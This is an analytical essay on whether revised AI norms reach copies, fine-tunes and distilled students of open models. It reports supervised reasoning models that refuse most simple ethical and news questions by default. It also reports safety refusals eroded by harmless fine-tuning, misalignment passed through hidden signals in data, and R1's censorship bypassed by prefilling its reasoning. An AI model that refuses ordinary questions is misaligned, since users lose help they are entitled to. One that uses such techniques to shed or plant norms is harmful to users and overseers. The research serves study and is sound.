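People who use open models through a hosting service can switch quickly. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, gave Lambert and Brand its monthly figures for the ten most used open models. Meta's share of the text processed by these models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, because no Meta model was in the top ten, though some use probably continued. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 had a 27.2% share by January 2026. To switch models on a service like this, a user may only have to change the model's name in a request.

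People who make new fine-tunes also mostly choose the newest popular models. Mistral's models were the parents of 57% of new descendants in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, a month after it released Llama 3.1, and by February 2026 Qwen had 69%. Meta still had 11% that month, though it had released few models since Llama 4 ten months earlier. The people fine-tuning its models were passing old Llama norms on to new descendants.

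Shares of new fine-tunes do not show what happens to existing ones. The hospital that adapted Llama 3.1 in 2024 would count once, in 2024, whether it has since retired that model, rebuilt it on a newer one or kept using it. A researcher could learn something by following individual accounts on the hub and checking whether the next version of the same fine-tune lists a newer parent. This would cover only people who publish their work and tag the parent correctly.

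The shift from Llama to Qwen also changes which norms people receive. A fine-tuner who switches from Llama 3.1 to Qwen replaces Meta's old norms with Alibaba's. If Meta had held a consultation in the meantime, the results would not reach this person.

Hugging Face's spring report says that engagement with open models lasts about six weeks on average and usually peaks almost immediately after release, citing *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* by Choksi and colleagues. This is the most direct figure on how long a model lasts, but also the hardest to interpret, because the report does not define engagement. The continued downloads of gpt-oss and Llama make it very unlikely that people stop using models after six weeks. If they did, old norms would be a minor problem. Attention and use differ a great deal on the hub. In the August report, only one model was among both the 25 most liked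 and the 25 most downloaded.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) released weekly download counts for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. These data should make better estimates possible, because a researcher could calculate how long a chat model's weekly downloads take to fall by half. Actual use would probably take longer to halve, because installed copies keep working after people stop downloading new ones.

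### Calculating reach

To calculate a revision's reach, divide the model family's use by kind of model, multiply each kind's share by the fraction that has adopted the revision, and add up the results:

reach = Σ (share of use × fraction that has adopted the revision)

The table applies this to two invented developers. Developer A serves most of its users itself, while most use of developer B's models happens outside B's own service. Both have the same adoption rates, which are also invented.

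| Kind of model | Adopted the revision | A: share of use | A: adds to reach | B: share of use | B: adds to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | 100% | 60% | 60 | 10% | 10 |
| Copies | 20% | 25% | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| Fine-tunes | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Distilled models | 0% | 5% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| **Reach** | | | **65.5%** | | **21.5%** |

The same revision reaches about three times as much of A's use as of B's, although the holders of copies and the makers of descendants behave the same way in both cases. By the formula, if B persuaded twice as many users of copies to update, the revision would reach ten percentage points more of B's use. Doubling the update rate among fine-tunes would add only 1.5 points.

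The formula assumes that updated models always follow the new norm and old ones never do. In practice, an updated model may follow it only some of the time, and an old one may already comply by chance. If A's updated models followed the revised norm in 90% of relevant conversations and the old ones never did, A's reach would be 59%.

Few of the actual figures are available. A developer knows how much use its own servers get, but not how much happens elsewhere, so it cannot calculate even its own share of total use. OpenRouter's figures cover one service. Hub downloads give only a rough idea of how popular public copies are compared with public fine-tunes. The best evidence here on adoption is the comparison of updated and earlier versions, which concerns downloads of copies. None of these censuses includes an adoption rate for existing fine-tunes or for distilled models.

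Adoption also grows with time as people retire old models. If old versions leave use with a half-life of 18 months, another invented number, the fraction still in use after t months is 0.5^(t/18), or 63% after one year and 40% after two. A half-life of six months would leave 25% after one year and 6% after two, while one of five years would leave 87% and 76%. The case for worrying about old norms depends heavily on the half-life, which these censuses don't measure.

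If the developer revises its norms every year, several generations will be in use at the same time. If the half-life is 18 months and everyone who drops an old version moves to the newest one, then after some years 37% of use outside the developer's servers will follow the latest revision just before the next one arrives. Another 23% will follow the revision before that, 15% the one before that, and the remaining 25% norms at least three revisions out of date. Two people could ask models from the same family the same question about an election and get answers that reflect different consultations.

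Many people who drop an old model will switch to another developer's, as the fine-tuners who left Llama did, and this can make reach misleading. Suppose that 60 of every 100 questions to a model family go to updated versions and 40 to old ones, and that half of the 40 then move to a competitor. The family now receives 80 questions, 60 of them still to updated versions, so reach has risen from 60% to 75% although nobody new has adopted the revision. A developer that wants to know how many people its consultation has affected should also count the users on the revised version.

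## Experiments on which norms survive fine-tuning

The calculation of reach counted every fine-tune that had not adopted a revision as still following the old norm. This simplifies the calculation, but training a model on medical notes or contracts may weaken the old norm by accident, or teach the model something that neither the developer nor the public wanted. Researchers have found that fine-tunes can keep their parent models' norms, lose them or acquire new ones.

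### When a model takes up its positions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four base models through post-training to see when they took up positions on contested subjects. They used Llama 3 with three and eight billion parameters and Qwen 3 with four and eight billion. At regular points in the training, they asked each model 550 questions, five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

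Their main measure, drift magnitude, is the change in the average probability of a stance *s* on a topic *T* over one stage of training:

M(s, T) = P(s | T) at the end − P(s | T) at the start

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on one of two public datasets, either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Alpaca barely changed that probability (0.01) but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The data probably explain the difference, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. People mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to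 give them views on immigration.

The second stage was preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three algorithms on two popular datasets and found that the positions from the first stage mostly held. They describe the changes as minimal, but with one dataset, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. Both exceed the 0.15 that they count as an effect of Alpaca.

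The researchers suspected that the model's positions had held because the better and worse answers in these datasets usually differ in tone or length, and seldom in the view they take. To test this, they had another model write two new answers to each of 9,453 prompts from the same datasets, one for a position and one against it. PPO, which penalises departures from the starting model, moved support on immigration by no more than 0.02 even with these data. SimPO had a modest effect. DPO, the third algorithm, strongly amplified positions that the model already leaned towards but moved it only part of the way towards the opposite ones.

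The hospital in the earlier example would normally use supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training that moved positions most. But supervised training moves positions towards those in the data, and medical notes contain nothing about disputed elections, so the old election norm has a fair chance of surviving. This evidence is indirect because Bhatia and colleagues started from base models, which had no trained norms to lose. They also cite a 2026 post that reports the same pattern for safety behaviour in Google's Gemini models.

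### Why refusals wear off

Refusals are less durable. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same in seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. After training on school mathematics, film reviews or code, both models complied with more harmful requests, and the effect was worse when the data included harmful examples.

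*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can substantially weaken refusals. To test whether a few examples that conflicted with the safety training were responsible, the researchers picked the 100 that conflicted with it least. This reduced the damage but fell far short of preventing it, so choosing data carefully gives a fine-tuner only partial protection.

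The fine-tuner may also fail to notice these changes. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt often held steady or improved after harmless fine-tuning, even though harmful output returned. A hospital that checked only the quality of its medical notes would have no reason to suspect that its model had changed in other ways.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation. They argue that language models are elastic: when further training disturbs a model, it tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training. Their theory compares two datasets that shaped the model, the large one from pre-training and the small one from safety training:

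size of pre-training data × shift away from it ≈ size of safety data × shift away from it

The shift is how much the difference between the model's output and the dataset changes. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pre-training data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model would move 10,000 times further from the safety data than from the pre-training data. The derivation assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation, so the ratio should not be taken literally.

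In their first experiment, the researchers saved three versions of a model at successive points in supervised training. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

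In the second experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers behaved better at first, but they deteriorated faster and became worse than the others before the decline levelled off. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

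The second dataset in that experiment taught the opposite of the first. Fine-tuning data such as medical notes does not teach a model to give unsafe answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how quickly a norm fades in ordinary use. But it suggests that a developer cannot make a norm permanent just by training on more examples of it.

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it shouldn't be thought of as a removable filter on a neutral core. This fits the evidence that a fine-tune inherits the old norms and that training on an unrelated subject can disturb them. Both happen because the norms are mixed in with everything else in the weights.

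Losing an old norm does not make a model adopt the revised one. If a model stopped giving both camps equal space, it would drift towards the kinds of text in its pre-training data, which might include partisan articles as well as encyclopaedias. It would not switch to starting with the certified winner, the approach favoured in the consultation.

When fine-tuning weakens an old norm, the model can appear to have adopted the revised one. A fine-tune that has become less likely to refuse might write the criticism of conversion therapy that OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec calls for, even if its maker has never read the Spec. The same model might also write the manipulative political messages that the Spec still forbids.

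### Opinions that nobody trained

A fine-tune can also pick up norms that don't appear in its training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one trained to favour sports teams from coastal parts of the United States and the other to favour southern teams. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. They asked both models and the original to rate their agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

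The prediction failed. The two fine-tunes gave similar answers to most questions, with no clear lean in either direction. But both occasionally gave answers far from the original model's. The original almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, while the fine-tunes sometimes rated theirs at 1. The fine-tunes also often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, compared with 5 for the original.

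The researchers tested only one pair of models on nine questions, which is too little to show how common this is. But their theory of what the training would do was reasonable and still wrong, so the maker of an ordinary fine-tune can hardly expect to predict such effects. The experiment followed earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in areas unrelated to programming.

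### Three ways of adding reasoning

Developers often retrain chat models to work through problems step by step before answering. They usually judge the retrained models by their mathematics and programming scores, although the training may affect many other behaviors. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared five ordinary chat models with ten reasoning models, all with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

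Of the ten models, three had learned from written examples of reasoning (supervised training), three had learned by trial and error with rewards for good results (reinforcement learning), and four were models DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

To measure toxicity, the team asked the models to continue 1,200 provocative sentences and scored the continuations with an automated tool. To measure stereotyping, they gave the models about 3,460 prompts containing prejudiced statements and had another model judge the responses. The table gives the average for each group in per cent, and lower is better.

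| Measure | Ordinary chat models | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, told to avoid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyping, encouraged to be biased but with no group named | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

The supervised models were the most toxic, and telling them to avoid toxic language made almost no difference. The reinforcement-learning models had the highest rates of stereotyping. Distillation left toxicity almost unchanged but roughly doubled stereotyping under neutral instructions. Each method did badly on some norms and better on others, which a single safety score would not show.

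In the privacy test, the team gave the models personal details of five people, such as email addresses, and then asked for one of those details. Sometimes they showed a model three examples of declining such requests before asking. Without the examples, the ordinary models disclosed the information in 86% of cases. With them, the ordinary models disclosed it in 22% of cases, the distilled models in 5% and the supervised models in 83%. The ordinary models had learned little of a privacy norm in training, but they could learn one from examples in the conversation, an ability the supervised models had largely lost.

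The supervised models also refused 83% of simple questions about whether an action was wrong, while the ordinary models refused 0.5%. The supervised models refused most factual questions about recent news too, and rarely answered them correctly. Kini and colleagues describe this as refusing by default, which looks more like general damage to the models than a stricter norm.

These figures are better evidence that popular reasoning models differ from ordinary chat models than that a particular kind of training caused the difference. All three supervised models belong to one series, so the results may reflect that team's data as much as its method. The reasoning models were also not always trained from the chat models they are compared with. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the distilled models as a fine-tune of the base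 version of Llama 3.1 8B. A base model has had no post-training, so the distilled model may never have learned some of the norms it appears to have lost.

Kini and colleagues also measured how far the reasoning models had moved from the ordinary ones overall. They used a quantity called KL divergence, which compares how probable an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is under the new model, P, and the old one, Q:

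D(P‖Q) = average over the new model's answers of [log P(y | x) − log Q(y | x)]

On the toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, the smallest supervised model scored 474, the distilled one 357 and the reinforcement-learning one 346. Ordinary instruction training, which turns a base model into a chat model, scored only 23. Longer answers raise these scores because small differences add up with each word.

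Kini and colleagues found that the models with the largest divergence tended to have the worst results, and they recommend using divergence as a warning signal. But the distilled model diverged slightly more than the reinforcement-learning one, even though distilled models as a group were much less toxic. A model's answers can therefore change a great deal while a particular norm barely changes, so whether a norm has survived has to be tested directly.

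### R1-1776, a revision by another company

In all these cases, the changes in norms were side effects or laboratory experiments. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity deliberately replaced some of DeepSeek's norms in DeepSeek-R1, a very large open model. The original model avoided many questions about Chinese politics or gave official answers to them.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) documented R1's original censorship. They collected questions from Reddit and Twitter, added some written by GPT-4o, and removed any that at least one of three other models treated as unsafe. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97% of these and refused the others outright. In a separate test with 30 questions on each of 96 topics, R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics.

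This norm was in the weights, so it also affected people who ran R1 on their own machines. But its effect depended on the language and the task. R1 censored almost all the questions when the team translated them into Chinese, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. When Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate texts on the same subjects, they found no censorship.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 sensitive topics. R1 gave no answer on 12, and on another 72 its answer contained none of the topic's key words, although its reasoning did. This rate is much lower than the one Naseh and colleagues found, partly because an answer that repeated the official line in the topic's own words would not count. Qiu and colleagues warn that companies building on R1 could pass these restrictions on to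 users who don't know about them.

Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company then built a multilingual censorship detector and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered it. It gathered factual answers to those prompts and trained R1 further. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reproduces Perplexity's February 18, 2025 announcement that it had published the new weights.

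eWeek gives an example of the difference. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. R1-1776 discussed the possible consequences for Nvidia, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

Perplexity's model card for R1 1776 describes an evaluation on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human and automated judges. It also reports that the new model performed as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 by sending it all 10,030 of their prompts through Perplexity's API, and none drew a censored answer. They had chosen these prompts because R1 censored them, so the censorship rate fell from 100% to zero.

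When Perplexity made R1-1776, it removed the old norm of censorship without ensuring that the model knew enough to answer well, so an uncensored answer could still be wrong. When asked about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin, the model described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1, which Naseh and colleagues used as a judge, identified both claims as false.

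The old norm was also recoverable. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 at its usual 16-bit precision and as a compressed 8-bit copy. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, while the 16-bit version refused none of them. Perplexity's own service had a similar problem because the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was running a compressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025. Naseh and colleagues do not say whether they ran their test before or after the fix.

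Rounding may explain how the censorship came back. Suppose a weight in the original model is 0.500, Perplexity's training changes it to 0.503, and compression rounds to the nearest hundredth. Both numbers become 0.50, which erases the change. If this happens to enough of the weights that matter, the compressed model will behave more like the original. Rager and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but they conclude that auditors should check the version people use.

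For R1-1776, that version may often be someone else's copy. Its Hugging Face page lists 12 compressed versions, 11 fine-tunes and one merge. Perplexity's revision could pass to all of them, but anyone who compressed the model would need to check that the revision survived.

Perplexity needed neither DeepSeek's help nor its permission for each change. This helps a developer that wants others to apply the results of a consultation to models it no longer controls. But another company could use the same approach to add political censorship, or to undo a norm that the public had supported. Perplexity chose the 300 topics with its own experts, without a public consultation. Few organisations could retrain a model as large as R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Naseh and colleagues say that academic researchers can't afford such training. Many more people could retrain smaller models.

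### How much of the old norm a fine-tune carries

Models seem most likely to keep their positions on subjects that the new training data don't cover. In *Value Drifts*, positions mostly held through later training unless the data took clear sides. Refusals and restraint about toxic language fade more easily, even when nobody means to weaken them. Deliberate training against a norm can remove it almost completely, though the censorship in the compressed R1-1776 suggests that traces may remain in the weights.

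So a fine-tune of an old model keeps some old norms, in varying strength, and picks up habits from its own training data. The parent model's age doesn't reliably predict how the fine-tune will answer a particular question. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than R1, and none took a random sample of the fine-tunes on Hugging Face, so their results don't show what share of real descendants still follows a given norm.

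A tester could check one fine-tune by putting the same questions to it and its parent and sorting the answers into three groups: those that follow the old norm, those that follow the revision, and those that follow neither. In an invented example, the parent answers 90 of 100 questions about disputed elections in the old way, giving each camp equal space and naming no winner. The hospital's fine-tune does so for 60, follows the revision in 10 by starting with the certified winner, and does neither in 30. Counting only the answers that follow the revision would give the fine-tune a score of 10% and hide the difference between the 60 answers that follow the old norm and the 30 that follow neither. The developer that held the consultation would have no record of what those 30 answers contain.

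## Experiments on which norms pass through distillation

Unlike a fine-tune, a distilled student often starts from another developer's weights, and it gets only text or scores from its teacher. People usually distil a model for its skills, so the training data may contain only mathematics or code. Several teams have found that even such data can pass on a norm. Yet the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 barely picked up its censorship, which was among the strongest norms measured.

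### A preference hidden in numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described a way for a student model to acquire a trait that is never mentioned in its training data. *Nature* published the full study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

In the main experiment, the team instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and think about them all the time. This teacher model then wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences. The team discarded every answer that broke the required format, leaving only digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano, with no instruction about owls, on these numbers. Then they asked this copy to name its favourite animal, wording the question 50 different ways.

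The student chose the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Results were similar for other animals and several trees. Training on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, or with a different one, did not have this effect.

Cloud and colleagues could not find any references to owls in the numbers, either by inspecting the most common answers by hand or by having another model search for hidden ones. When they put the numbers into a conversation with GPT-4.1 nano instead of training it on them, its choice of animal did not change.

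Harmful tendencies can pass in the same way. The team trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, a kind of training that makes it misbehave more widely, and then had it solve school mathematics problems with written reasoning. They removed 56% of the answers, including all that were wrong or that a judge model flagged as suspicious. A fresh GPT-4.1 trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 8% of the time, and some of these answers recommended murder. The rate was below 1% for models trained on the answers of well-behaved models.

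In the owl experiment, the preference existed only in the teacher's system prompt, which a downloaded copy of the model would not include. A student can evidently absorb a norm like this into its weights.

The effect depends on whether the teacher and student share a starting point. Students did not reliably acquire a preference from a teacher built on a different base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that they share a starting point.

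Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights W, and a little training changes the teacher's to W + t. On a given piece of text, this alters the teacher's output by about Jt, where J records how strongly each weight affects the output. The student now takes one small training step towards the teacher's output. If the training uses squared error, with step size η, the step is:

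s = η JᵀJt

Its overlap with the teacher's own change is:

s · t = η ‖Jt‖²

A square is never negative, so whatever the text is about, the student moves in the direction the teacher moved or, in rare cases, at right angles to it. A student with different starting weights differs from the teacher in many ways besides t, so nothing guarantees the overlap. The proof covers only one small training step, while real training takes many.

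Open models show the effect less consistently. Qwen2.5-7B passed on a preference for cats and eagles but not for kangaroos or leopards, and nobody knows why. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of training a small adapter. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results might have another cause. Even if LoRA is responsible, the effect would still matter for the many people who use it to train student models.

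### Caution learned from science answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used correct answers to questions in science, technology and mathematics, which are much closer to ordinary distillation practice than number sequences are.

Tang and Yen made two teachers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 unfinished sentences, each with two possible endings. One sentence begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. During training, they pushed the model's internal signals towards the opposite ending, so each teacher had to learn its ending despite that push.

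The result was measured with ManagerBench, a test in which a model runs an operation and must choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3% and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%. The three models scored about the same on knowledge and reasoning tests.

Both teachers and the original model then answered 16,364 questions. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 that every version could answer correctly and took one correct answer from each. The three training sets therefore covered the same questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. The researchers trained separate students on each set, using three small models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. They also repeated the procedure with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The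 table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each student avoided harm.

| Student | Before distillation | Qwen3 teacher, harm-accepting | Qwen3 teacher, original | Qwen3 teacher, harm-avoiding | Mistral teacher, harm-accepting | Mistral teacher, harm-avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 10.4 | 16.4 |
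| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 30.3 | 30.7 |

With the Qwen3 teachers, all three students leaned the way their teacher did. The largest gap, 58.7% against 31.0%, was between two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from the same developer as its teachers. Those figures are from a single training run, and the averages over three runs were 55.5% and 32.3%. Granite and Ministral, which come from other developers, still had gaps of 23 and 15 percentage points.

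Distillation also improved the students as intended. Qwen2.5-7B's score on unseen science questions rose from 37% to between 55% and 58%, depending on the teacher, so a developer looking only at that score would have had no reason to prefer one teacher to another.

Distillation from Qwen3 seems to have made Ministral and Granite more cautious in general, since both avoided harm more often than before even after learning from the harm-accepting teacher. That teacher made them less cautious only relative to students of the original model. The extra caution also extended somewhat to scenarios where only property was at risk. In these, Qwen2.5-7B chose the practical option 93.5% of the time before distillation and 85.4% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher.

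The Mistral teachers had much less influence. They differed from each other by 27 percentage points, almost as much as the Qwen3 teachers, which differed by 31, yet the two Granite students ended up within half a point of each other. Tang and Yen did not establish why. Similarity between models from the same family doesn't explain it, because the gap was only six points for Mistral's own Ministral but nearly 14 for Qwen2.5-7B.

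Two standard tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, produced no consistent pattern. This is only weak evidence that refusals do not pass through distillation, because the teachers hardly differed on these tests. All three Qwen3 versions complied with about 5% of HarmBench's requests, so their students had almost no difference to inherit. The results suggest that training a teacher to be more careful in one respect won't make its students more careful in all respects.

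### The words that carried it

Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to particular tokens. At each position in a teacher's answer, they gave both teachers the preceding text and recorded each one's most likely next token. They called the actual token a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted it and the other teacher did not.

Only about 2% of positions met this definition, and most of them looked trivial. The 40 most frequent divergence tokens for each teacher were mainly small words, punctuation and formatting, and none were about harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

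The researchers then retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Granite while ignoring these positions. The gap between the students of the two teachers shrank from 23.5 points to 9.5 for Granite, and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen positions did not shrink it appreciably. So 2% of the text accounted for a substantial part of the effect, but far from all of it. Finding those tokens also requires two versions of the teacher that differ in the norm. A developer that still has its model from before a revision would have such a pair, but most people who distil someone else's model would not.

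Paraphrasing the teachers' answers before training did not remove the traces. Tang and Yen had each of the three small models rewrite the answers, and students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often in every combination of rewriter and student.

The rewriter also added tendencies of its own, so using a second model to clean up training data in effect adds a second teacher. Training on the original Qwen3's answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance by about ten points. When Ministral, the least cautious of the three, rewrote those answers first, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before distillation.

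In a last variant, the student wrote its own answers and the Qwen3 teacher only scored their probability. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 35.8% of scenarios with the harm-avoiding teacher as scorer and in 28.4% with the harm-accepting one. For Granite, the figures were 42.5% and 33.4%. These gaps are smaller than those from teacher-written answers, but they appeared without the students training on any text their teachers wrote.

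### R1's students and the missing censorship

DeepSeek published R1 along with six smaller models distilled from it, which were built on Qwen and Llama models and trained on about 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. Each distilled model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, or 15 to 30 questions.

In most of the censored answers, the student wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, and then refused, a pattern the team had not seen in R1. These cases mostly concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. The researchers think it plausible that a few censored answers had slipped into DeepSeek's training data.

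The way R1 censors may explain why so little of its censorship passed to the students, though this has not been tested. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skips this step when it censors a question. Naseh and colleagues found that they could defeat the censorship by starting the reasoning for it, with a phrase such as "Okay, the user is asking". R1 then fully answered 97.86% of the questions. If DeepSeek's data consisted mostly of worked solutions, the data would have taught the students to reason first, which defeats the censorship in R1.

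The team also tried to transfer the censorship on purpose. They added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a public set of 1,000 reasoning examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture, and asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan. The student censored 82% of its answers with ten added examples and 95.5% with 30. When the researchers replaced R1's stock answers with one fixed refusal sentence, ten examples raised the rate to 98.5%.

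The student's censorship was hard to detect from its test scores. After training with 30 censored examples, it solved 81.2% of the problems on a mathematics test, compared with 84.6% after training without any and 77% before training. On two other tests, it did slightly better than the student trained without censored examples. But the censorship spread to other topics that are sensitive in China, and the student began to answer some science questions without reasoning first.

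Thirty examples were nearly 3% of that training set but would be only 0.004% of a set the size of DeepSeek's. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of examples or their share matters more. Hundreds of thousands of samples from a heavily censored teacher transferred almost none of its censorship in one experiment, while a handful of samples on a censored subject transferred nearly all of the censorship on that subject in the other.

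### Improvements that students lose

The norms discussed so far are ones that a student model's maker might not want. A consultation depends on the opposite case, in which a developer improves its large model and expects the improvement to carry over to its small distilled models.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied debiasing, an improvement that is easy to measure. Their models were classifiers, which sort texts or images into categories, and by "bias" they meant reliance on a misleading shortcut in the training data. For example, an image classifier might recognise water birds by the water behind them and fail when such a bird appears on land. The researchers applied eight existing training methods for preventing this to language and image models of various sizes, then distilled larger models into smaller ones.

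The main measure was the gap between a model's score on familiar data and its score on difficult data, where the shortcut fails. The students generally had a larger gap than their teachers, and tended to have a larger one than models of the same size trained by the same method without a teacher. Distillation had raised the students' scores on familiar data but barely changed their scores on difficult data.

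Students learned most from teachers close to their own size. A better teacher did not reliably help, and a much larger one sometimes made a tiny student more dependent on shortcuts. A student's overall robustness could also look stable while its resistance rose for one kind of shortcut and fell for another.

These experiments studied shortcuts in classifiers rather than norms in chat models, so the results can only suggest what might happen to a chat model. Suppose the developer in the election example trains its large model to start its answers with the certified winner, then distils a small version for phones. The small version might apply the revised norm to a presidential election, which resembles the training examples, but fail to apply it to a contested vote in a trade union.

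Cheng and colleagues propose, among other remedies, starting the student from its teacher's weights. The preference for owls passed between models because they shared a starting point, so the step that protects an improvement might also transfer unintended traits.

### Why the results differ

The content of the training data seems to matter most. A few direct examples of a norm had far more effect than thousands of samples on other subjects, even though the student in the Taiwan experiment came from a different developer than R1. To predict whether a student will follow its teacher's old election norm, it helps to check first whether the data contain answers about elections.

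Experiments in which the training data do not mention the norm appear to conflict. Cloud and colleagues found effects only when the two models had the same starting point, while Tang and Yen found them between models from different developers. The type of training data may explain the difference. A list of numbers has no meaning that different models could share, so any trace of the teacher is probably specific to its own weights. A written solution contains hundreds of choices of wording, and slight preferences among phrases may convey the same attitude to any model trained on a lot of English. The paraphrasing experiment supports this explanation, because a signal that only one model could pick up should not survive rewriting by another.

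If so, much of what Tang and Yen measured may be ordinary meaning too faint for a person to notice. It would be hard to filter out, and changing the base model would protect against it only to a limited extent.

The kind of norm probably matters too. Willingness to accept risk is a general attitude that could plausibly affect how a model writes about almost anything, including physics. Certain subjects trigger R1's censorship, and a worked algebra solution doesn't involve them. The old election norm is more like the censorship, so a student trained only on the old model's mathematics would probably not pick it up. The student might pick up a more general reluctance to take sides, if the teacher has one. No one has tested norms as specific as these with the methods used for owls and for caution.

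When a developer estimates the reach of a revision, it should not assume that a student follows the old norm just because an old model taught it. Searching the student's training data cannot prove that the student did not learn the norm. Cloud and colleagues argue that safety evaluations may need to examine where a model and its data came from as well as how it behaves.

### Students of models that nobody released

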